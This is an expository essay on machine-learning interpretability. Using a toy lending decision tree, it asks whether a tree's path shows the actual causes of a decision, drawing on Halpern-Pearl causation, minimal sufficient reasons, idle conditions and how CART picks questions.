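# Post-hoc explanations, interpretable models and whether a decision tree's trace shows what caused a decision

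## What it means for an explanation to show how a decision was made

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how people can understand what a model does with its inputs and why it produces its outputs. The field has two main approaches. One is the post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's decision that a separate method produces after training. The other is the inherently interpretable model, whose designers restrict its form so that a person can follow its computation. The usual example is a small decision tree, in which a sequence of questions about the input leads to an answer at the end of each branch.

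People who read an explanation will usually take it as the reason for the decision. Sometimes this matters a great deal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that India's central bank requires lenders to give the main reasons in writing when they reject a loan application. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) mentions that a rejected applicant might use a reason to strengthen the next application, or to contest a false premise in the hope of overturning the decision. Both efforts are wasted if the stated reason had nothing to do with the rejection.

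### Trained models and why some are hard to read

A trained model is a formula or a set of rules whose details come from data rather than from a programmer. In supervised learning, the most common set-up, a training program takes many inputs paired with correct outputs and adjusts the model until its outputs are close to the correct ones. The model can then produce outputs for new inputs. Turning an output into a decision often takes another step. For example, a spam filter discards a message when the model's confidence that it is spam passes a threshold.

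When a model is trained on examples, nobody writes down why an input should get a certain output. Lipton imagines a set of training pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A model trained on them might label every orange object a basketball and still score well on similar pictures. Alan Turing described the general problem in 1950 when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", a passage Bau quotes in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024).

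This ignorance is greatest with neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the answer on. Large networks have billions of weights, and anyone who has the file can inspect every one, but the numbers have no labels. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, that developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The survey describes neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection, though researchers disagree about how common such neurons are. Watching the outputs isn't enough to tell what a network has learned either, because two networks can behave identically on every test while one relies on features that hold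 up in new situations and the other on a shortcut like the colour orange.

People call a model a black box when they cannot read it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that may be quite simple but that its owner keeps secret.

A decision tree is much easier to follow. Each question usually concerns a single feature of the input, and the answer leads either to another question or to a final output. Bau's example is START, a tree for sorting emergency patients, which ambulance crews can memorise and apply in seconds. An input's path is the series of questions and answers it passes through, from the first question to the final output.

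Here is a smaller tree, for an imaginary lender. The first question is whether the applicant has missed a payment. If yes, the output is "decline". If no, the second question is whether the applicant has high debt, where yes leads to "decline" and no to "approve". Three people apply:

| Applicant | Missed payment | High debt | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | decline |
| 2 | no | yes | decline |
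| 3 | no | no | approve |

### Transparency, post-hoc explanation and the border between them

Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns "how does the model work?", from post-hoc explanation, which concerns "what else can the model tell me?" He is right to word the second question modestly, since a post-hoc explanation can give useful information about a model without describing its mechanism.

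Transparency can hold at three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning, as when a question in a medical tree picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training method. For linear models, which add up weighted features, we can prove that training will reach a unique solution, but we have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. The lender's tree is simulatable and decomposable regardless of how its rules were produced.

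A post-hoc explanation can be a heat map of the pixels that most affect an output, a list of the most similar past cases, or a sentence written by a second model. Lipton points out that human explanations may well be post-hoc too, because people may make a decision through one process and explain it through another.

The line between post-hoc explanations and interpretable models is not sharp. Lipton argues that no family of models is inherently interpretable, and that a very deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), a paper on financial decisions, likewise warns that a long tree or list of rules can be hard to read even if its structure is transparent. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that nobody will understand an enormous tree by looking at it, even though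 every question in it can be read. Someone has to process the tree first, perhaps by extracting the one rule that applies to a given person, or by comparing two neighbouring branches to find a change that would flip the output. A separate algorithm can do this after training, so the result is post-hoc in terms of timing.

People can misinterpret even a readable tree. Sokol and Vogt cite a 2022 finding by Bell and colleagues that people who look at a drawing of a tree tend to pick the feature in the first question as the most important one, though it may not be.

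*Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) sets out conflicting definitions from thirteen works. Some writers treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Others define interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, which makes causation part of the definition. Rudin defines an interpretable model mainly by constraints on its form, which a model could satisfy without anyone having asked about causes.

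Sokol and Vogt propose distinguishing explanations by where their information comes from. Some explanations come directly from the model's own structure, while others come from a second model or a different representation of the data. This distinction is more useful for finding out what caused a decision than whether the explanation was produced before or after training. A rule copied from a huge tree is part of the tree's computation, no matter when it was copied. A rule from a second model that imitates the first may also be correct, but someone has to check that it matches what the first model does.

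### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation shows how a decision was made if it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation "faithful" if it accurately reflects the process behind a model's output, and "plausible" if people find it convincing. An explanation can have one property without the other. Suppose a model labels a picture "cat", and the explanation given is that the picture contains whiskers and a tail. Most people would find that convincing. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) discusses this case and suggests that the label may really depend on patterns of texture. If so, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A heat map of the relevant patches of texture would be faithful, but most people would find it very confusing.

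An explanation can help its users without being even roughly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model arrived at its answers. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't test faithfulness either, because a person who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need one.

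The distinction matters in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing to give that judge. Engineers looking for a fault have a similar problem. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) warns that an after-the-fact rationalisation may fit the observed behaviour and still have little bearing on the underlying error.

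Jacovi and Goldberg insist that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs checking like any other. Their example is attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word of the input counts at a given point in a language network. Several researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation before experiments cast doubt on them. In the same paper, Jacovi and Goldberg also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation simpler than the model must lose some information. There is still no settled way to measure that degree. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions, so the results can vary across tasks and models.

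### Interventions and but-for causes

A more direct check is to intervene, which means setting one variable to a chosen value and observing what changes downstream. For example, someone could paint out only the whiskers and tail in the cat picture and run the model again. Barez and colleagues treat this kind of manipulation as what separates a causal claim about a network from a description of it. A network's internal numbers may encode information that the network doesn't use. If altering those numbers also changes the output, that is evidence that the network uses the information.

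The simplest notion of cause that fits such a test is the but-for cause, a condition without which the outcome would not have occurred. If removing the whiskers and tail also removes the label "cat", they were a but-for cause of the label. If the label stays, they were not, but they may still have contributed, because a cause fails the test when something else would have produced the same outcome without it. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause also covers such cases.

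A trace here means any step-by-step record that someone offers as an account of how a decision was made. A trace shows how the decision was made only if it has causal provenance, which means that it records what actually produced the decision, so that changing the recorded causes has the effects the record implies.

### Three questions about where a decision came from

"Why did the model do that?" can mean at least three things, and Lipton's example of orange basketballs helps distinguish them. Suppose the model labels a picture of a pumpkin "basketball".

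One question is what caused this output inside the model. Here the cause is the pumpkin's colour, which we can test by turning the pumpkin green in the picture and running the same model again.

Another question is why training produced a model that works like this. Here the answer is that the training pictures contained no other orange objects, and the experiment is to add some traffic cones and train again. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast "why did a model do X on Y input" with "why did the model develop this behavior?" and complain that interpretability research mostly stops at the first question. An advantage of explaining training is that the explanation can apply to every model the process produces. But the question has to be asked carefully, because examples that come late in a training run have more influence on the model. The answer to "which examples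 are responsible?" therefore depends on whether one considers the run as it happened or imagines reshuffling the data and retraining.

The last question is whether the feature causes the outcome in the world. Orange paint does not turn a pumpkin into a basketball, but no experiment on the model could show that. The mistake is obvious here but harder to spot with loans. A model that uses high debt as a feature might predict defaults very well, even if unstable income causes the defaults and the debt is only a sign of it.

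Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, explain why better models and better explanations do not close this gap. Here *f* is the real process, *h\** is the model that approximates it, and *g\** = *E*(*h\**) is the explanation that some method *E* computes from the model. Checking the model's reliability means comparing its predictions with the outcomes of *f*, and checking the explanation's faithfulness means comparing *g\** with *h\**. Neither comparison involves how *f* produces its outcomes, so even if both showed perfect agreement, the model might still work quite differently from the real process.

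The argument is about opaque models, but it doesn't seem to depend on their opacity. A small decision tree is its own explanation, but that doesn't make it represent the world any more accurately.

### What to use when the stakes are high

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes, partly because any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also claims that complicated models often do hardly better than simple ones when the data are structured and the features meaningful, as in a lender's records. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results, finding problems in the data and reprocessing them brought larger gains.

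Others would keep the opaque models and accept post-hoc explanations within limits. Lipton worries that insisting on transparent models to win doctors' trust could hinder better health care, and notes that post-hoc methods do not reduce predictive performance. The limit is that anyone offering such an explanation should set a clear objective for it and show evidence that it meets it. Oh and Jin accept post-hoc explanations as a source of hypotheses, provided that scientists bring in evidence from outside the model.

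Most practitioners have used post-hoc explanations. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) attributes this to a belief, which Rudin disputes, that performance and interpretability inevitably trade off. Rudin's case is strongest for tables of meaningful features, and it is much less clear what her advice would mean for a large language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses that problem because, it argues, post-hoc methods can succeed on an ordinary language model, but ordinary training optimises for prediction and does nothing to guarantee that they will.

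## What a decision tree's path records

Rudin's advice is easiest to accept for a small decision tree, because the path an input takes through the tree is the entire computation that produced the output. But a path is a list of questions and answers, and people tend to read it as a list of reasons. These lists can differ even in the lender's two-question tree from the previous section.

### The lender's tree as equations

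To work out which answers caused an output, we need a model of what depends on what. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) use a list of variables with an equation for each. An equation works like an assignment in a computer program, where the variable on the left gets its value from the variables on the right, and never the other way round. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a value we choose and leave the other equations unchanged.

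For the lender's tree, let *M* be 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 if not, and let *D* be 1 if the applicant has high debt and 0 if not. For the tree's steps, let *T_M* be 1 if the tree declines the applicant at the payment question, and let *T_D* be 1 if it declines the applicant at the debt question.

- *T_M* = *M*
- *T_D* = (not *T_M*) and *D*
- *decline* = *T_M* or *T_D*

The middle equation contains "not *T_M*" because the tree only gets to the debt question if it hasn't already declined the applicant.

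Applicant 1 has a missed payment and high debt, so *T_M* is 1, *T_D* is 0 and the output is "decline". If we set *M* to 0, *T_M* becomes 0, but *T_D* becomes 1 and the output is still "decline". If we set *D* to 0 instead, nothing changes, because the tree declines this applicant before it checks debt. So neither the missed payment nor the high debt is a but-for cause. Taken at face value, this would mean that no single fact about the applicant caused the rejection, which can't be right.

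### Actual causes

Lawyers and philosophers have known about this problem for a long time. Halpern and Pearl describe two fires advancing on a house. If fire A burns the house down first, many juries would call it the actual cause of the damage, even though fire B would have destroyed the house anyway. In an example from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, but we still want to say that Suzy broke it and Billy didn't.

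Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause went through two versions before Halpern simplified it in this paper. Under the modified definition, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. *X* = *x* and the outcome both happened.
2. There is another value *x′* for *X*, and a set *W* of other variables (possibly empty), such that the outcome does not happen if we set *X* to *x′* and freeze the variables in *W* at the values they actually had.
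3. *X* is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets conditions 1 and 2.

When *X* stands for several variables, Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause". When *W* is empty, condition 2 is the ordinary but-for test. The earlier versions also allowed *W* to take values that never occurred, so they needed an extra clause to avoid counting too many things as causes.

In the bottle example, we add one variable for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle and one for whether Billy's does. Billy's rock didn't hit, so we hold that variable at "no" and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle then stays intact, which makes Suzy's throw a cause. Billy's throw fails this test because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever Billy does.

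Applicant 1 is the same kind of case, with the debt question in Billy's role. We freeze *T_D* at its actual value of 0 and set *M* to 0. Then *T_M* is 0, *T_D* stays at 0 and the output becomes "approve", so the missed payment is an actual cause of the decline. High debt is not one, because *T_M* is 1 whatever we do to *D*. It isn't part of a larger cause either, since the missed payment meets condition 2 by itself and condition 3 rules out anything extra.

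This result depends on including the tree's steps in the model. If we write only *decline* = *M* or *D*, every applicant gets the same decision as before, but freezing a variable no longer helps, and we have to change both *M* and *D* to get an approval. The modified definition then gives a single joint cause, "missed payment and high debt", and each of the two is only a part of it. Halpern gets the same answer for a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and a dropped match, either of which would have been enough to start it.

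The answer changes with the choice of variables, which may look arbitrary. Halpern and Pearl call this "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it moves the argument to which model is the better representation. People can argue about that for a long time when the subject is a fire, but the argument should be short for a decision tree, because its steps are written in the program and anyone who has the program can look them up.

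Some researchers deliberately leave out the steps. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) shows how to look for actual causes among the feature values of a classifier treated as a black box. It distinguishes strong causes, which explain the output by themselves, from weaker ones, which explain it only in combination with others. Applicant 1's missed payment and high debt would count equally as weaker causes. That is a fair description of the lender's rule, but it omits that the tree never checked the debt.

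### An answer on the path that caused nothing

Applicant 2 has no missed payment but does have high debt, so the path is "no missed payment", "high debt", "decline". High debt is a but-for cause, since without it the tree would approve the loan. If we set *M* to 1 instead, the tree still declines the applicant, only one question earlier. Freezing *T_D* at 1 or *T_M* at 0 doesn't change the output; with *T_M* at 0, the tree goes on to the debt question as before. The clean payment record is therefore on the path without being a cause of the decline, and an applicant who took the path as a list of reasons would wrongly think that record counted against them.

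This verdict is less robust than the one for applicant 1 because it depends on how we write the middle equation. If we write it as *T_D* = (not *M*) and *D*, every applicant still gets the same values. But if we then freeze *T_M* at 0 and set *M* to 1, *T_D* drops to 0 and the output becomes "approve", so "no missed payment" becomes an actual cause.

Halpern discusses the same difficulty using the example of a train. An engineer flips a switch, so the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If the model has a single variable for which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival. If it has one variable for "went left" and another for "went right", flipping the switch is a cause, because we can hold "didn't go left" fixed and undo the flip, and then the train takes neither track and doesn't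 arrive. To address this, Halpern gives less weight to situations that are less normal than what actually happened, such as a train staying off the left-hand track when the switch points left. The idea goes back to *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008), which concluded that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations".

Normality doesn't obviously help with the tree, because the argument about applicant 1 also relied on an odd situation, in which someone with high debt and no missed payment gets past the debt question. A better reason for preferring "not *T_M*" is that it matches the program. The tree checks the payment record only once, but the equation with "not *M*" would describe a program that checks it again at the debt question. So even for a tree with two questions, settling what caused an output requires looking at how the program runs,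 not just at a table of inputs and outputs.

Applicant 3 has no missed payment and no high debt, and is approved. Changing either answer would turn the approval into a decline, so both are but-for causes. Halpern proves that a but-for cause is an actual cause under all three versions of the definition.

Not everyone accepts the definition. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's original account, and complains that most of them just adjust a definition until it gives the right answers on a list of examples. Beckers argues that this can't produce agreement because there are "too many examples and even more intuitions", and starts instead from the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect. The modified definition is equivalent to one way of making this idea precise,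 which is a point in its favour, though Beckers prefers another. The verdict on applicant 1 seems fairly safe in this dispute, since that case has the same structure as the rock-throwing case, which these definitions were designed to get right. I would put less weight on any definition's verdict about applicant 2 unless the equations follow the program closely.

### Swapping the two questions

Now suppose that the lender asks about debt first and about missed payments second. The new tree also declines everyone who has either problem and approves everyone else, so no applicant could tell the two trees apart from their decisions. The paths and the causes are another matter:

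| Applicant | Path, payment question first | Actual causes | Path, debt question first | Actual causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed payment | missed payment | high debt | high debt |
| 2 | no missed payment, high debt | high debt | high debt | high debt |
| 3 | no missed payment, no high debt | both answers | no high debt, no missed payment | both answers |

Applicant 1 gets a completely different trace from the new tree, and both traces are correct. Each is a true record of one run of one program. Neither is a true account of the lender's rule, which is to decline anyone with either problem and which has no order in it. A method that works only from inputs and outputs, as SHAP does in its basic form when it divides a prediction among the features, cannot distinguish the two trees at all. (These trees at least agree about everyone, whereas equally accurate trees can also compute different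 functions.)

The order of the questions matters to applicant 1. Suppose the missed payment was a clerical error, and the applicant has it corrected and reapplies. The tree with the payment question first will now decline the application because of high debt. Lipton's two uses for a reason, to strengthen the next application or to overturn the decision, both require knowing what would have changed the output. Applicant 1's path contains the actual cause, but we can only learn what would have changed the output by looking at the tree's other paths.

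### Minimal sufficient reasons

We can describe the reasons for an output in a way that doesn't depend on the order of the questions. Some of an input's feature values are a sufficient reason for the output if, with those values fixed, the output stays the same whatever values the other features take. The reason is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. In symbols, for an input *v* with output *c* from a classifier *κ*, a set of features *S* is sufficient if *κ*(*x*) = *c* for every input *x* that agrees with *v* on *S*. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. Other writers call it a PI-explanation (for "prime implicant").

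A reason is minimal here if we can't drop any of its features, even if a shorter reason exists. *ExplAIner* (2026) gives an example of an input with four features and two minimal reasons. One consists of the first and second features, and the other of the first, third and fourth.

We can also ask what it would take to change the output. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the output if we let them vary and hold the rest fixed. Applicant 1 has two minimal sufficient reasons, "missed payment" and "high debt", and one contrastive explanation, which contains both features. Applicant 3 has one minimal sufficient reason, which contains both answers, and two contrastive explanations, because changing either answer is enough to lose the loan. In general, every minimal sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and we can work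 out all of one kind from a complete list of the other.

These notions come from logic but are close to the causal ones. Suppose the only variables are the features and the output, and we can set each feature independently. Freezing a feature at its actual value then makes no difference, so the actual causes under the modified definition are exactly the contrastive explanations. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, also define a "sufficient cause", which their theorem makes equivalent to a minimal sufficient reason under similar independence assumptions. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) argues that causal explanations have all the formal properties of logic-based ones. But this agreement holds for a classifier described only by its inputs and output. Once the tree's steps are variables too, "missed payment"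 and "high debt" no longer have the same causal status for applicant 1.

Izza and colleagues recover some of the information about the steps by considering only reasons made up of conditions on the path. In the original tree, applicant 1's path reason is "missed payment", since the path has no question about debt. Applicant 2's path reason is "high debt". The other condition on applicant 2's path, "no missed payment", is redundant, or idle, because the output would be the same without it. An idle condition cannot be a but-for cause, because the conditions in the reason already guarantee the output whatever the idle feature's value.

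### Why some trees must have idle conditions

One might hope that a better training method would produce trees without idle conditions. Izza and colleagues prove that for some functions no method can. Their example has *m* features, each either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one feature is 1:

*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₘ) = *x*₁ or *x*₂ or … or *x*ₘ

Any tree that computes this function correctly, and tests a feature only when its value could still affect the output, is a single chain of *m* tests, whatever order the features come in. If the first feature tested is 1, the output must be 1 and the branch ends. If it is 0, the output depends on whether any of the remaining features is 1, which is the same problem with one feature fewer. The same argument applies to each later test until no features remain.

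If only the last feature in the chain is 1, the input's path has *m* conditions, and the first *m* − 1 each require a feature to be 0. The last condition is sufficient for the output by itself, so the path is *m* times as long as the reason, and we can make *m* as large as we like. In the lender's tree, *m* is 2, and applicant 2 has the long path.

How often this happens depends on the inputs. If all combinations of features are equally common, half of the inputs leave the chain at the first question and very few reach the end. But if each feature is a rare warning sign, most inputs with output 1 have just one sign. With 20 equally common signs, such an input passes through an average of nine and a half idle conditions before reaching the one that matters.

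A tree has no redundant conditions only if every path is a minimal sufficient reason. Izza and colleagues show that such trees can represent only a narrow class of functions, and argue that trees trained on real data are very unlikely to represent a function in that class.

### How to find the idle conditions

A simple algorithm removes idle conditions from a path. It starts with all the features on the path and tests them one at a time. To test a feature, it lets that feature take any value and walks through the tree from the top. At a question about a feature that is still fixed, it follows only the branches that agree with the path. At any other question, it follows every branch. If the walk reaches a different output, the feature has to stay in the reason; otherwise, the algorithm leaves it out.

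The features that remain at the end form a minimal reason. We kept each one because freeing it would have allowed a different output. Any features we freed later can only have made more outputs possible, so we still can't drop a feature we kept.

Izza and colleagues illustrate this with a published tree for tic-tac-toe positions. Its features are whether player X holds certain squares, and its output is 0 or 1. One path to the output 1 has five conditions: X does not hold the middle, top-left or bottom-left square, but does hold the bottom-right and top-right ones. Only three paths in the tree lead to the output 0:

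- X holds none of the middle, top-left and bottom-right squares.
- X holds the bottom-right square but none of the middle, top-left, bottom-left and top-right squares.
- X holds the top-left square but none of the middle, bottom-left and top-right squares.

If we free the middle square first, all three of these paths still conflict with some fixed condition, so that square drops out. The top-left square also drops out, because the only path that requires X to hold it also requires X not to hold the top-right square. Freeing the bottom-right square would unblock the first path to 0, so that square stays. The bottom-left square drops out. The top-right square stays because it alone still blocks the other two paths. Two of the five conditions are left: X holds the bottom-right and top-right squares. The researchers also list all eight combinations of the other three squares, and the output is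 1 every time.

The algorithm needs at most one walk through the tree for each feature on the path, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of features times the size of the tree. When a path has several minimal reasons, the order in which we check the features can affect which one we find. Finding the reason with the fewest features is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

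### How common they are

Izza and colleagues list 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other papers, and every one has at least one path with an idle condition. Several are like the lender's tree in having three paths, one of which has two conditions where one would be enough.

The results for optimal sparse trees are more surprising, because specialised programs build these trees to be as small and accurate as possible so that people can read them. In four published trees by the programs OSDT and GOSDT, between 55% and 75% of the paths had idle conditions. The tic-tac-toe tree is one of these, and its worst path is the one above, where 60% of the features are idle. The trees have only five to nine paths each, so these percentages come from just 29 paths.

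Another of the four predicts recidivism from a person's age, prior offences and juvenile crimes. For a 20-year-old with two priors and no juvenile crimes, the prediction is "yes". Age and priors are enough to produce this prediction, whether or not the person has juvenile crimes. As with applicant 2, someone who read the path as a list of reasons would find a point in the person's favour among the reasons for an adverse prediction.

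The researchers also trained new trees on 67 public data sets. When they used Interpretable AI, a tool designed to produce readable trees, and limited the depth to six questions, an average of 32.1% of paths had idle conditions. With an older program called ITI, the average was 46.9%. The results varied widely across data sets. Interpretable AI's tree for a set of pen-written digits had 61 paths and no idle conditions. Its tree for a lending data set had 23 paths, and 73% of them had idle conditions. On those paths, idle conditions made up an average of a quarter of the features. The affected paths covered 80% of all possible inputs, but not necessarily 80% of borrowers, because the count gives equal weight to every combination of feature values, including some that may never occur.

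Deeper trees have longer paths, and the gap can be much larger. One path in an ITI tree for thyroid data had a length of 40, but its minimal reasons contained only five or six features. Izza and colleagues describe the worst of these cases as having over seven times as many idle features as needed ones. That probably overstates the problem, because they compare the path's length with the number of features in the reason, and an ITI tree can test the same feature several times on one path. Some of the extra tests may only narrow the range of a feature the reason needs. Even so, nobody could tell from such a path which five or six features matter.

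### Whether the criticism counts against trees

Izza and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't call decision trees interpretable if interpretability means having succinct explanations. Some researchers do use the word this way, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) still defines interpretability by the succinctness of the information that justifies a prediction. But a tree with idle conditions is still simulatable in Lipton's sense. A clerk can follow applicant 2's path by hand, get the right answer and see exactly how the tree arrived at it.

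Defenders of trees can also point out that idle conditions are quick to remove. Removing them from a tree by Interpretable AI took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree. For many other kinds of model, finding even one minimal reason is computationally hard. Izza and colleagues agree, and argue that trees are attractive because we can compute rigorous explanations for them efficiently, not because their paths are good explanations as they stand.

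This answers most of the practical complaint. A lender could run the algorithm on every rejection and send out the shorter list, which would still be faithful because the algorithm works on the tree itself. But the reply doesn't support the idea that people can read the reasons off the tree themselves. According to *No silver bullet* (2023), a follow-up to this work, human decision makers will usually need a program to find anything less redundant than the path. That seems too pessimistic for a tree with two or three questions, where one can compare the paths by eye, but it is plausible for the thyroid tree.

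The shorter list may still include conditions that would be unnecessary for any real person, because it guarantees the output for every combination of the remaining features, even impossible ones. Izza and colleagues describe a version of their method that can take account of known constraints on the features. The shorter list also can't replace the path for an engineer who wants to know why a run went down the wrong branch. The engineer needs every answer on the path, including those the shorter list omits, because a wrong answer to an early question may have sent the input there. For doctors, however, Izza and colleagues worry that superfluous conditions could distract from the symptoms that are crucial for a diagnosis.

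### Rule lists and points scores

Other readable models have similar problems. A decision list is an ordered series of rules in which the first rule whose condition is true determines the output. The lender's tree is easy to rewrite as one: if the applicant has missed a payment, decline; otherwise, if the applicant has high debt, decline; otherwise, approve. A later rule's condition may not be enough to guarantee its output, because an earlier rule with a different output could apply first. To guarantee the output, a reader has to add that no earlier rule applied, but this is unnecessary for any earlier rule that gives the same output, as the payment rule does for applicant 2.

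*No silver bullet* tested decision lists as well as trees and found that the explanations people get by inspecting either kind of model often contain significant redundancy. Lists are worse than trees in theory, because finding a single minimal reason is computationally hard for a list, although existing methods are fast enough in practice. In decision sets, where the rules have no order, two rules with different outputs may apply to the same input, or no rule may apply, so the model's output isn't always clear, let alone the reason for it.

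In a points score, several reasons can each be sufficient at the same time, with none coming first. A lender might give one point for each of four warning signs and decline anyone with two or more points. An applicant with all four signs has six minimal sufficient reasons, one for each pair, and would have to remove three signs to be approved. In the lender's tree, the order of the questions decided which of applicant 1's two problems caused the rejection. If the score simply adds up all the points before comparing the total with the threshold, the computation doesn't single out any pair as the cause.

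## How a tree gets its rules, and how many other trees would do as well

The lender could have used either of two trees that make the same decisions but reject applicant 1 for different reasons. Applicant 1 might reasonably ask why the lender has the tree it does. The answer depends on how the tree was trained, which no path through the finished tree shows.

### How a greedy program chooses the questions

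CART, a method from 1984, is still one of the most popular ways to grow a tree. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The program finds the single question that best separates the training cases by outcome, divides the cases into two groups by their answers, and repeats this within each group. It stops splitting a group when all its cases have the same outcome or the tree reaches a size limit. The end of that branch, called a leaf, gives the group's most common outcome as its answer. The method is "greedy" because it picks the best question at each step and never changes that choice later.

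To compare questions, CART usually measures how mixed the resulting groups are. For a group of *n* cases, where a share *p*₀ have one outcome and a share *p*₁ have the other, the weighted Gini impurity is

*n*(1 − *p*₀² − *p*₁²)

The impurity of a group of *n* cases is zero if every case has the same outcome and *n*/2 if the group is evenly split. The program adds up the impurities of the two groups that each question creates and picks the question with the lowest total.

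Suppose the lender has records of 24 past borrowers:

| Missed payment | High debt | Borrowers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 3 | all defaulted |
| yes | no | 5 | all defaulted |
| no | yes | 4 | all defaulted |
| no | no | 12 | all repaid |

Half of the 24 borrowers defaulted, so the impurity at the start is 24 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 12. If the payment question comes first, the eight borrowers with a missed payment all defaulted, so their group has an impurity of 0. The other group has 16 borrowers, 4 of whom defaulted, so its impurity is 16 × (1 − 0.0625 − 0.5625) = 6. If the debt question comes first, the seven borrowers with high debt all defaulted, so their group also has an impurity of 0. The other group has 17 borrowers, 5 of whom defaulted, so its impurity is about 7.06. Since 6 is less than 7.06, CART puts the payment question first. It then uses the debt question to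 separate the remaining 16 borrowers perfectly, which produces the lender's original tree.

The lender cares about mistakes, but the program measures impurity because a greedy program that counted only mistakes would often detect no progress. Suppose 8 of 40 borrowers defaulted, and a question splits the 40 into two groups of 20, with all 8 defaulters in one group. Most borrowers in each group repaid, so predicting the majority outcome gives 8 mistakes both before and after the question. But the impurity falls from 12.8 to 9.6, because the defaulters are now all in one group.

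### What one borrower can change

If we replace one of the five borrowers who had only a missed payment with someone who had only high debt and also defaulted, the counts of 5 and 4 swap, and so do the two impurities. CART then puts the debt question first, and the tree rejects applicant 1 for high debt.

The tree rejects people like applicant 1 for a missed payment because the past defaulters included one more person with only a missed payment than with only high debt. We found that this difference is a but-for cause of the tree's form by changing the training data and training again. This difference has nothing to do with applicant 1, and hardly anything to do with whether missed payments are worse than high debt.

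In this example both trees compute the same rule, so they make the same decisions. With more features, the decisions usually differ. The program chooses each later question based on the cases that reach that point in the tree, so a different first question produces different groups of cases and may lead to different questions for all of them. When two possible first questions are nearly tied, the choice between them can therefore change every path below.

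### Optimal trees

A greedy program can also produce a much larger tree than it needs, because the best question taken alone may be a poor start for a whole tree. Programs for optimal trees compare whole trees instead. In the version that Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) use in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, the program looks for the tree *T*, up to some maximum depth, that minimises

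*C*(*T*, *D*) = (share of the training cases *D* that *T* gets wrong) + *λN*(*T*)

where *N*(*T*) is the number of leaves and *λ* is a penalty for each one. Rudin explains the penalty as an exchange rate: if *λ* is 0.01, we would give up 1% of training accuracy to make the model one leaf smaller.

With *λ* at 0.01, the lender's tree scores 0.03, since it makes no mistakes on the 24 borrowers and has three leaves. A tree with only the payment question gets 4 of the 24 wrong and has two leaves, so it scores about 0.187. Adding the debt question therefore improves the score considerably, despite the extra leaf. But the tree with the debt question first also scores exactly 0.03, with either set of borrowers. Which of the two trees an optimal program returns may depend on a detail such as the order of the columns in the lender's file.

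Finding an optimal tree is NP-hard, but recent programs can do it for small trees on data sets with hundreds of thousands of cases. Once the first question is fixed, the best subtree on each side doesn't depend on the other side, so the programs can solve each side separately. They also store the answer to each subproblem in case it comes up again.

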